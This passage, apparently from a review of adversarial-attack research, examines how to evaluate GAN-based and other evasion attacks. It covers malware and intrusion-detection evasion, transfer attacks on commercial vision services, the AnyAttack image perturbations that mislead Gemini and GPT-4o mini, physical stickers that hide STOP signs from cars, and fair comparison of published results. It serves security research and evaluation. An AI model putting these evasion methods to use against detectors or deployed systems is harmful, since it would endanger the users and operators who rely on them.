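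An altered program should count as a success only if it evades the detector and still works. Evaluators need to record both results for each program, because multiplying the overall evasion rate by the overall rate of working programs doesn't reliably give the share that do both. Stricter checks that programs still work can lower the count of successes considerably. In *A study on functionality validation for windows malware mutating using reinforcement learning*, adding such checks reduced the number of adversarial programs but raised the proportion confirmed to work.

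With network traffic, the equivalent test is to send the packets. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Traffic Against Deep-Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System in Industrial IoT* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this than IDSGAN does. Its GAN changes a description of individual packets, which software can convert back into real packets, and fixed rules keep those packets within the network's protocols. The features are then calculated from the altered traffic, so a connection count always matches the packets it is based on.

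Yao and colleagues report an evasion increase rate (EIR) of up to 99% against nine detectors on two recorded datasets. They report a gain of about 30% when the attacker didn't know exactly which features the detector used. If that gain is the EIR, a detector that caught 90% of the original traffic would still catch 63% of the altered traffic. Most of the attack's success appears to depend on the attacker knowing exactly which features the detector uses, an assumption that critics also questioned in MalGAN.

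Well-formed packets may still fail to do damage. Yao and colleagues note that a flood loses its purpose if it no longer delivers many packets in a short time. An evaluator could test for this by sending the original and altered floods to an isolated server and comparing how much each slows the server down.

Timing also makes attacks on recorded traffic different from live ones, because a live sender has to commit to the first packets before knowing what the later ones will be. *NetGuise* (2026), which generates altered traffic to evade classifiers that use a connection's opening packets, reports traffic validity and overhead along with evasion. In its first experiment, the generator works with the whole opening stretch of a recorded connection, so the paper treats the result as an upper limit and not as evidence of live evasion.

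## Do laboratory results carry over to commercial and physical systems?

Researchers may call an attack "real-world" because it fooled a company's online service, because it worked after being printed and shown to a camera, or because it made a finished product such as a car fail. These are different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

To show that an attack works against an online service, evaluators have to send the service altered images and compare its answers with those for the originals. This test doesn't cover printing, because the service receives the files exactly as the attacker made them. For a physical attack, evaluators have to make the object and film it from various distances and angles and in different light, with an ordinary object as a control. They may still run the footage through a research model on a laptop. To test a complete product, they have to observe what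 the product does, because it may combine many camera frames or ignore a brief error.

### Four commercial vision services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) took 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and altered each in 180 ways, varying the surrogate network, its training and the attack. They sent the altered photographs to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. None of their nine attacks trains a generator, but the scoring problems the researchers encountered apply to any attack.

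A commercial service returns several labels, each with a confidence score, and its labels don't match ImageNet's. For one photograph of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand the labels they would accept for each class. They ignored labels with a confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon, or below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. An image counted as misclassified if no acceptable label remained. It counted as "matched" if the service returned a label for the same wrong class that the surrogate had predicted. An image could be both matched and correctly classified, since the service might return an acceptable label alongside the wrong one.

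| Service | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These are averages over all attacks made on ResNet surrogates. They include images that the service would have misclassified without an attack, and that share may be large for Google. Mao and colleagues fitted a linear model to estimate how much each service and each attack contributes to the misclassification rate. For DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, the estimated rate is about 18% on Google and 2% on Amazon. For the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), it is about 31% and 15%. DeepFool's changes are so small that most of its 18% on Google is probably ordinary error. The estimates are rough because the model assumes that an attack adds the same number of percentage points on every service.

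Random noise also fooled the commercial services, more often than many of the gradient attacks did under the same cap. The researchers randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 patterns per image until one fooled the surrogate. The resulting images had misclassification rates of 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on Amazon. A change of 0.1 is about 25/255, well above the usual ImageNet budgets, and may simply damage the picture. A test of a generator on a commercial service therefore needs a control with noise of the same size.

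Some laboratory findings held up on the services and others didn't:

| Laboratory finding | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| Single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones | Confirmed: FGSM was 7 points ahead of projected gradient descent (PGD) |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Between 3% and 10% of images matched |
| Simpler surrogates work better | VGG-16 beat both smaller and larger VGG networks by about 8 points |
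| VGG surrogates transfer best | No family of networks was best |
| A higher cap per pixel helps transfer | Success followed the overall length of the change (L2) much more closely |

The result for targeted attacks is weaker than it looks, because the target was whatever wrong class the surrogate had picked, which may often have been similar to the correct one, and any of the several labels the service returned could match it. FGSM may have led because it changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, which makes its changes larger in L2 norm than PGD's under the same cap. A generator could gain an advantage in the same way, so papers should report the L2 norm of its changes as well as the cap.

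### AnyAttack on commercial chatbots

*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested a generator on commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A frozen network called CLIP turns a target picture into a list of numbers. The generator turns that list into a pattern of noise, which the attacker adds to an unrelated photograph. Training adjusts the generator so that CLIP's numbers for the altered photograph resemble those for the target picture. If the attack works, a chatbot shown a landscape might describe the dog in the target picture. The method uses no discriminator and changes no pixel value by more than 16/255.

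Training took 520,000 steps of 1,800 images each, or about 940 million images. The researchers then trained the generator further on a smaller dataset, with two extra surrogate networks alongside CLIP.

The commercial test used 100 target pictures and two models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model received an altered photograph and a text, and classified the text as highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant to the image. Either of the first two answers counted as a success. The table shows the number of successes out of 100. For each of the older attacks, it shows the better result of two versions.

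| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 0 | 2 |
| SU | 0 | 12 |
| SASD-WS | 5 | 28 |
| AnyAttack | 31 | 38 |

AnyAttack's rates are based on 100 images, so their margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Chance could explain its ten-image lead over SASD-WS on GPT-4o mini, but its lead on Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

"Partially relevant" is a lenient standard. A text about a man walking a dog is partially relevant to any photograph of a man, altered or not. The comparison does not include unaltered photographs, so it does not show how often such matches occur without an attack. AttackVLM's scores of 0 and 2 suggest that they were rare. *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024), which tests an attack based on a diffusion model, includes this control, and unaltered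 images scored 0% on all four commercial systems it tested.

AnyAttack's lead may also come from its extra surrogates. In a laboratory test of matching images to text, it scored 44.8% with them and 17.5% without, while SASD-WS scored 24.8%. Zhang and colleagues report no commercial result without the extra surrogates, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the generator itself contributed. They also write in their abstract that the attack "seamlessly transfers" to Claude Sonnet and Microsoft Copilot, among other systems, but for those two they show examples of successful attacks and give no success rate.

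### Why tests of a service expire

Google and OpenAI have since replaced both models, and AnyAttack's rates of 31% and 38% are poor predictors of its rates against their successors. Katzir and Elovici's experiment showed that changing only a model's starting weights can change which examples fool it, and a successor usually differs in its data and architecture too.

A service can also change while keeping the same name. Mao and colleagues note that Amazon describes its vision service as continuing to learn from new data. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews of attacks on intrusion detectors for ignoring that modern models keep changing.

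An update may make a service easier or harder to fool, so an out-of-date attack result isn't evidence that the service is now safe. Evaluators should record the date and exact model version and keep every image and response, so that they can resend the same altered and unaltered images after an update. A drop in the success rate would show that some of the old images no longer work, but not that the service was safe, because an attacker could train a new generator on newer surrogates.

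### Printed objects

A printer can't reproduce pixel values exactly, and a camera then records the print at a different size, at a slant and in changing light. Attackers simulate these changes while they design the pattern, so that it works on average across them.

Researchers have used GANs to design physical objects meant to mislead vision systems. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator to draw patterns for eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, while a discriminator keeps the patterns close to real frame designs. *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) produces a roadside poster meant to push a driving model's steering off course as the car approaches. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) searches the inputs of an already trained GAN for one that generates a natural-looking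 picture. The picture is printed on clothing and is meant to hide the wearer from a person detector.

The effect of fooling a model on a given share of camera frames depends on the system. A door with face recognition might open after a single misidentified frame. A steering error matters mainly if it lasts, and an average error in degrees doesn't show whether the car would leave its lane. A detector that misses a person in 70% of frames still detects them in the other 30%, which may be enough to raise an alarm.

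In experiments with printed stickers on STOP signs, distance alone could decide whether an attack worked. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, rebuilt three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that try to hide a sign from a detector. These attacks optimise the sticker directly and don't use a GAN. The table gives the share of frames in outdoor tests in which each attack hid the sign from the research model it was designed against.

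| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

RP2 works best from far away and FTE from very close. When the researchers tested their version of FTE at the distances used in the original FTE paper, it succeeded 98.7% of the time, about twice its average over the full 30 metres. A physical success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distances at which it was measured.

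### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang and colleagues then tried the same three attacks on four commercial cars chosen from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They don't reveal which four they tested or which results belong to which car. One car recognised only STOP signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one, labelled C2, recognised both.

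The attacker had no access to the cars' software, so the researchers made the stickers using two public object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates. They drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, with light levels between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed the unaltered signs on all three runs.

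The three attacks, two surrogates and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations, each tested three times. Two combinations, both against C2's recognition of STOP signs, succeeded on all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models.

The average understates the risk to C2, because an attacker who knew the target was C2 could choose a sticker that had worked on it every time. But three runs are very few. A sticker that worked in all three could have a true success rate as low as 29%, and one that failed in all three could have a rate as high as 71%. The researchers argue that more runs would probably have given the same results, because a car has many chances to detect the sign on each approach.

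They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate includes every car sold by five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands.

The earlier *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), however, reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car system in real driving. FTE had also fooled one unnamed vehicle in its designers' tests, but it failed on all four cars here. These results are compatible, because an attack can work reliably on one product and fail on most others. A success on a single car is therefore weak evidence about cars in general.

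### How a car's memory changes the success rate

Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory after it was hidden. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. C2 and the two cars that recognised only speed limits still responded as if the sign were there.

To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. To make a false sign appear, it only has to work once. Suppose the car has m separate chances to detect the sign during its approach, and the attack succeeds at chance i with probability fᵢ. Then

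success at hiding a sign = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

success at showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

where m = d / (v·t), for a car that can detect signs from distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to store one. If every fᵢ is 50% and m is 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and showing a false sign 97% of the time.

By this measure, RP2's success in the distance experiment falls from 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. The measure can also reverse a ranking. Frame by frame, SIB is about three times as good at hiding signs as at creating false ones, but over a whole approach it creates false signs 87.6% of the time, almost twice its rate for hiding real ones. An improvement to an attack may also make little difference over a whole approach. One design raised RP2's frame-by-frame success at creating false signs from under 70% to over 80%,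 but its success over a whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

The exact percentages depend on assumptions about independence and the storage time t. Multiplying the probabilities assumes they are independent, but frames from one approach share the same sticker, light and camera. If an attack worked throughout half of all approaches and failed throughout the rest, it would hide the sign 50% of the time, however large m was. The experiments show only that t is at most one second. At 30 miles per hour over 30 metres, an attack with a 90% chance of success each time would hide the sign in 79% of approaches if t is one second, but in only 1% if t is a twentieth of a second. The researchers averaged over this range.

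Memory can't explain all the failed attacks on the rooftop either. Every attack failed on the car without it, and the only car that any attack fooled, C2, had it. The low speed may also have made the sign harder to hide. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with under 4 seconds at 30, so it had about six times as many chances to detect the sign. The attacks might work better at normal speeds.

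Even this test doesn't show that the attack causes harm, because it measured what the car displayed to the driver, not whether the car or the driver failed to stop.

### What real attackers do

A successful attack on a product still doesn't show that real attackers would use that method. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, which is usually guesswork or an old trick. They also note that a model is only one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, such as those that need many queries. Spammers have to get past all four layers and may never learn which one stopped them.

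Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for gradient-based attacks and found none. They also obtained phishing pages from a security company whose detector had been unsure about some 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

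Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Query counts therefore leave out the time people spend on an attack. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed from leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in money.

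*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also argues that attackers can rarely see an intrusion detector's gradients or query it, and that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), a survey by Wang, Ko and colleagues, leaves out white-box attacks as unrealistic but includes defences against them. Apruzzese (2022) reports that realistic changes to phishing pages that need little effort made detectors 3% to 10% worse, although some detectors showed no significant effect.

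The phishing evidence is incomplete because it includes only pages the detector was unsure about, which excludes any adversarial example that fooled it with high confidence. Incident databases likewise contain only what someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't prove no attacker uses gradients, and they call for better ways to detect such attacks after the fact.

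Generators could also reduce what an attacker needs. Training one takes gradients and computing power, but a criminal could download one that someone else had trained and use it without either. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature. A published generator might save a criminal some of that work, though its output could have a recognisable signature.

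### When rare attacks matter

Some attacks may be rare but so harmful that they are still worth defending against. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a robust one that resists attacks but makes more ordinary mistakes. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error caused by an attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. Leaving out training costs, the robust model is worth having if

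c_a / c_n > (1 − p)·z / (p·(A − z))

If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z < A·p. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worth using only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need a robust model and can often manage the risk in cheaper ways, such as redesigning the surrounding system.

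A robust model can be worth its lower accuracy when one successful attack does great harm. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and making the model robust lowers its accuracy from 95% to 90%. The robust model is then worth using if a successful attack does more than about 560 times as much harm as an ordinary error. Such a ratio is implausible for a spam filter but quite possible for a bank or a car. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An honest borrower may return the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad.

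The threshold also depends on the attack success rate. If attacks fool the ordinary model only half the time and otherwise do no harm, the threshold rises from about 560 to 1,250. At a success rate of 10% or less, the robust model in this example is never worth buying, because it makes errors on 10% of all inputs. A company could therefore decide to buy a robust model if it used the 51.6% success rate from the original traffic-sign papers, but not if it used the 6.67% measured on real cars.

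## When can two published results be compared?

Suppose one paper reports a 60% success rate for its attack and another reports 50% for a rival attack. The first attack may not be better, even if both papers count successes the same way and allow the same change to each pixel. Its attacker may have known more about the victim model or used far more computing time, or the rival attack's code may have been faulty.

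### Four assumptions about the attacker

Papers use the term "black-box" for very different attackers. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four assumptions.

| Assumption | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Queries before the final input | none, or interactive, so that each query can depend on earlier answers |
| Detail of the victim's answers | the predicted label, scores for the top few labels, or scores for every label |
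| Quality of the attacker's data | no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the victim's training data |
| Quantity of the attacker's data | too little to train a useful model, or enough |

"Overlap" refers to the kind of data, not the individual images, so an attacker who holds half of CIFAR-10 has complete overlap with a victim model trained on the other half.

An attacker who sends no queries gets no answers, so the four assumptions allow 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no attack for 12 of them, including all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data but little or none of it resembles the victim's. They consider this perhaps the most realistic case, because anyone can collect images from the internet but few people can sample a company's private data. They also found only one attack designed for a victim that returns scores for the top few labels, although many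 commercial services return such scores.

They place AdvGAN among the attackers with the most help: interactive queries, scores for every label, complete overlap and enough data. Xiao and colleagues say their attacker has no prior knowledge of the training data, but they only kept the attacker's images separate from the victim's.

The classification has no separate category for attacks like AdvGAN's static version, which queries the victim but doesn't adjust later queries to earlier answers. Two attacks can therefore match on all four assumptions and still differ in success as much as AdvGAN's static and dynamic versions did.

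*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* trains its generator on paintings, comics or X-rays and never queries the victim. Suya and colleagues classify the attack as having too little data and no overlap with the victim's training data. Both labels are debatable. The training set of about 80,000 paintings was not small, and most of the surrogates were trained on ImageNet, as the victims were. For attacks that use only a downloaded surrogate, Suya and colleagues judge overlap by the surrogate's training data. By that rule, only the experiments with an X-ray surrogate clearly have no overlap. Readers therefore need to classify each experiment separately, even within one paper.

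### Unequal access in the AdvGAN paper

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN's black-box version on adversarially trained networks. On MNIST, AdvGAN attacked a local copy of the target, model B, trained on B's outputs. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the optimisation attack didn't use B's outputs, and relied on examples made on a different network, model A, transferring to B. On CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet was the source of the examples for these two attacks, and the target was a ResNet.

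| Adversarial training | MNIST: FGSM | MNIST: optimisation | MNIST: AdvGAN | CIFAR-10: FGSM | CIFAR-10: optimisation | CIFAR-10: AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| single-step | 3.1% | 3.5% | 11.5% | 13.6% | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| ensemble | 2.5% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 10.5% | 9.6% | 12.5% |
| iterative | 2.4% | 2.5% | 12.2% | 23.0% | 21.7% | 24.3% |

On MNIST with single-step adversarial training, AdvGAN's 11.5% is more than three times either rival's rate. The lead could come from the generator, from the queries or from both. (The attacker in this test doesn't know about the defence, so the queries presumably went to model B before its adversarial training.)

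A fair rival would have attacked the same local copy as AdvGAN. Because the dynamic version keeps retraining that copy on its own adversarial examples, the rival should also have been able to submit its examples and retrain the copy, with the same number of queries. Such attacks already existed: Xiao and colleagues mention an earlier one that trained a local substitute through queries. The reverse test would train AdvGAN on model A and allow it no queries. For single-step adversarial training on MNIST, the paper fills only half of this table:

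| Attack | Model A, no queries | Local copy of model B, with queries |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM / optimisation | 3.1% / 3.5% | no result |
| AdvGAN | no result | 11.5% |

Another experiment in the paper suggests how much the difference in access could matter. When FGSM used the undefended version of model B instead of model A, its success rate against the iteratively trained model B rose from 2.4% to 9.0%. That would cut AdvGAN's lead from about ten points to three. The same switch raised FGSM's rate from 3.1% to 6.0% against single-step training, but barely changed its rate against ensemble training or any of its CIFAR-10 rates.

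This isn't a fair comparison either, because AdvGAN didn't have full access to model B here. But more access to the undefended network doesn't always help against the defended one. When AdvGAN had full access to the undefended model B, it fooled the iteratively trained version only 6.6% of the time, about half its rate with the local copy. The missing results are therefore hard to predict without running the experiment.

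The published comparison shows that a complete system that used queries beat two attacks that didn't, but it doesn't show that a generator is better than an iterative attack.

### Giving the older attack the same help

Suya and colleagues ran the missing kind of experiment for a different attack, ODS-RGF, which Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) proposed in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*. ODS-RGF estimates the victim's gradient by querying the victim with slightly changed images, and it uses surrogates to choose changes likely to have varied effects on the victim's scores. Tashiro and colleagues compared it with other attacks, including the Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no surrogate.

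The test used 300 ImageNet photographs that the attacked ResNet-50 classified correctly. Each attack had to make the model output a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05. ODS-RGF, which used four surrogate models, needed about half as many queries as the Square Attack.

Suya and colleagues then extended the Square Attack in the same way. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first makes adversarial examples on four surrogate models and submits them to the victim. It runs the Square Attack only on the images for which these examples fail.

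| Attack | Surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | four | 100% | 117 |

The strengthened baseline needs less than a tenth as many queries as the method meant to improve on it. Its average of 117 queries probably combines many images that took one query with a few that took thousands. If every failed transfer led to the usual 2,317 queries, the first query must have succeeded for about 95% of the images.

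The result overturns only one of the paper's claims. Tashiro and colleagues reported the number of surrogates and called the two attacks "comparable" under this kind of pixel cap. For untargeted attacks, the Square Attack needed fewer queries, 60 against 78. Their stronger evidence was for changes limited by overall length (L2), where ODS-RGF cut the average for targeted attacks from 11,647 queries to 1,285. Suya and colleagues report no strengthened baseline for that case.

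The same problem arises for any generator that learns from surrogate models and then refines its output with queries. Comparing it with an attack that uses no surrogates can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the generator and how much from the surrogates.

Extra information doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to a victim model that returns only its top label and that label's score. Their version beat the existing attack for this setting but mostly lost to SignFlip, which ignores the score. A baseline that uses less information therefore still belongs in the comparison.

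### Equal steps or equal time?

Papers often give every iterative attack the same number of steps, as Wang and colleagues do in their 2026 benchmark. But a step can take much longer in one attack than in another, and an attacker is more likely to have a deadline than a limit on steps.

Suya and colleagues compared transfer attacks on a DenseNet-201, first for 100 steps each and then for 30 minutes per batch of five images. All the attacks were variants of I-FGSM, the repeated form of FGSM. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM at equal steps but better at equal time, because its steps took about half as long. With enough steps, MIDI-FGSM's targeted success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and this still took less time than 40 steps of Admix-FGSM.

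Running an attack for longer can also make it less successful. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, one attack's success peaked after about ten steps, although its loss on the surrogate models kept improving. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until success levels off, but finding that point requires testing the victim model. An evaluator who stops each attack at its peak therefore uses information that a transfer attacker isn't supposed to have.

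Training time also affects whether results for generators can be compared. Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on paintings, with an Inception-v3 as the surrogate. After one pass through the data it transferred well to adversarially trained victim models, and after ten passes it worked better on ordinary ones. Choosing the number of passes separately for each victim model would therefore inflate the generator's results.

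There is also more than one way to measure effort. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks on language models, separately records queries, elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations, a count that doesn't depend on the hardware. Which attack is best can depend on the measure. In a test by Suya and colleagues, the BayesOpt attack succeeded more often than RayS when both had few queries, but RayS succeeded much more often when both had the same running time. An attacker with a strict query limit would prefer BayesOpt, and one with a copy of the model in a locked device would probably prefer RayS.

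Defence rankings can also change under a new test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several attacks under a fixed query budget. In its benchmark, 17 CIFAR-10 defences move at least five places in the ranking for L2 perturbations.

### The price of training a generator

A generator costs a great deal before its first output and very little afterwards. Suppose an attacker wants to alter N inputs. An iterative attack takes t_iterative seconds for each, so the total is N · t_iterative. A generator takes T_train seconds to train and t_generator seconds per input, for a total of T_train + N · t_generator. The two totals are equal when

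N = T_train / (t_iterative − t_generator)

If training takes 10 hours, the iterative attack 1 second per input and the generator 0.01 seconds, then

N = 36,000 / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 36,400

These times are invented, but they show how much the number of inputs matters. For 1,000 inputs, the iterative attack finishes in 17 minutes and the generator in just over 10 hours. For a million inputs, the iterative attack takes more than 11 days and the generator about 13 hours.

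T_train should include every run that the attacker needed. If four failed runs came before the successful one, the break-even point in this example rises to about 182,000 inputs. The generator's own time can be close to zero because, as Poursaeed and colleagues point out, a universal pattern only has to be added to each image.

Xiao and colleagues compared AdvGAN's speed with that of FGSM and the optimisation attack but didn't report T_train, so readers can't calculate the break-even point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) would be a more useful comparison, because it is much stronger than FGSM and much faster than the optimisation attack. If each PGD step takes as long as FGSM did in their test, 100 steps take about 6 seconds per 1,000 inputs. With the invented 10 hours of training, the break-even point is then about 6 million inputs, while all of MNIST contains only 70,000 images. On small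 networks like these, speed is a weak argument for using a generator unless the attacker has to alter inputs live or will lose access to the victim model after training.

Even without timings, readers can roughly estimate the break-even point between a generator and an iterative attack by counting gradient computations through the surrogate. dSVA, the generator in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, trains once on each of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. An iterative attack could use the same number of gradient computations to alter 128,000 images with 10 steps each, or about 4,300 with 300 steps each. The real break-even points are higher, because this count leaves out the computation needed to run and update the generator.

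Training a generator on fewer images takes less computation. The generator in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* trains on 4,000 images for at most 60 passes, or 240,000 gradient computations, the same number that a 10-step attack would need for 24,000 images. Once trained, it was 28 times as fast as an iterative attack called MIG on one detector. The speed-up varies by detector because MIG must compute gradients through the detector for every new image, which takes longer on some detectors than others.

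### Same attack, different code

Two papers that both compare their attack with "APGD", an improved version of PGD, may still have different baselines if they use different implementations of it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original researchers' code. It allowed each one at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both the forward passes that compute an answer and the backward passes that compute a gradient.

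They scored each implementation by how small a change it needed. As the permitted change grows, the model's accuracy under attack falls, and a stronger attack makes it fall sooner. Let A be the area under this accuracy curve for one implementation. Let A_best be the area when every image gets the smallest successful change that any tested attack found, and let R be the area if no attack ever succeeded. Then

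optimality = (R − A) / (R − A_best)

An implementation that always matches the best known result scores 100%, and one that never succeeds scores zero.

On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in a library called AdvLib and only 26% in another called ART. Both tests measured the size of the attack's changes by summing them over all pixels. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in AdvLib. With five, ART's version reached the cap on passes before it could look for smaller changes. The extra starts might have helped without the cap, so the 26% reflects both the default setting and the cap.

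The original code isn't always the strongest version either. On ImageNet, with a limit on how much any pixel could change, APGD scored 39.1% with its creators' code and 97% in AdvLib, which uses a different loss by default. A paper that followed good practice by using the original code as its baseline could therefore have beaten only a much weaker version of the attack.

Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. One attack's original code crashes unless every image is misclassified at the start. The TorchAttacks library's version of DeepFool can fail with an indexing error when it processes images in batches. In the Foolbox library, the FMN attack can crash while limiting the number of changed pixels. Many implementations return the last adversarial example they tried instead of the best one, which is harder to notice than a crash.

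In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that weak implementations of attacks can make a vulnerable model look safe. Weak implementations of existing attacks can also make a newly proposed attack look better than it is.

AttackBench doesn't include trained generators, which have a further source of error. An evaluator has to use the original researchers' released weights or retrain the generator, and a badly trained generator may run without an error message. The weaker results in Hoang and colleagues' rerun of MalGAN may be an example. It is sensible to reproduce an attack's published result in its original setting before using it as a baseline elsewhere.

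### Deciding whether two numbers may be ranked

A difference between two experiments doesn't always rule out a ranking. If an attack wins with a smaller perturbation budget or less access, the difference makes its win more convincing. The ranking fails if the difference helped the winner, or if nobody can tell which side it helped. A reader can check for such differences in this order:

1. **The test:** the victim, the images, the goal, the way of counting successes and the perturbation budget.
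2. **The attacker:** the four assumptions of Suya and colleagues, plus the surrogates and the number of queries.
3. **The effort:** training, steps, restarts and tuning.
4. **The code:** whether each attack reproduces its own published result.
5. **Chance:** whether the gap is larger than the variation between images and between training runs.

In the dSVA paper, the dSVA attack fooled Swin-B, a vision transformer, 59.8% of the time. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, another generator-based attack, LTP, fooled a different vision transformer, ViT, 53.5% of the time. Both attacks are untargeted, neither queries the victim model, and both papers use the 1,000 photographs from the 2017 contest.

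Two differences in the test put dSVA at a disadvantage, so they don't undermine its higher success rate. Its perturbation budget was 10/255, compared with 16/255 for LTP. The rates also seem to be based on different totals. All the Swin-B percentages in the dSVA paper fit a total of 956 images rather than 1,000, probably because the paper excluded images that Swin-B misclassified before the attack. The benchmark doesn't describe such a filter.

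But the two numbers can't be ranked, because the victims and the surrogates both differ. ViT may be easier or harder to fool than Swin-B. dSVA also used two vision transformers as surrogates, and these probably resemble Swin-B more than the benchmark's usual surrogate, a ResNet-50, resembles ViT.

The dSVA paper shows how much the surrogate can matter. It includes CDA, the generator-based attack by Naseer and colleagues, with several surrogates, all at the same budget as dSVA.

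| Attack | Surrogate | Swin-B | PiT-B | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | ResNet-152 | 11.8% | 5.9% | 93.0% |
| CDA | one vision transformer | 62.1% | 59.7% | 92.8% |
| dSVA | two vision transformers | 59.8% | 50.5% | 96.8% |

Changing the surrogate raises CDA's success on Swin-B by 50 points, far more than the six-point gap between dSVA and LTP. The last two rows are much closer to a fair comparison, because they use the same victims, images and budget. On Swin-B, CDA leads by only 22 images, which could easily be chance. On PiT-B, another vision transformer, CDA leads by nine points with one fewer surrogate, so it ranks first there unless a second training run gives a very different result. dSVA leads by four points on VGG-16, but its extra surrogate may explain that.

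## Do GAN-based attacks hold up when all methods are tested alike?

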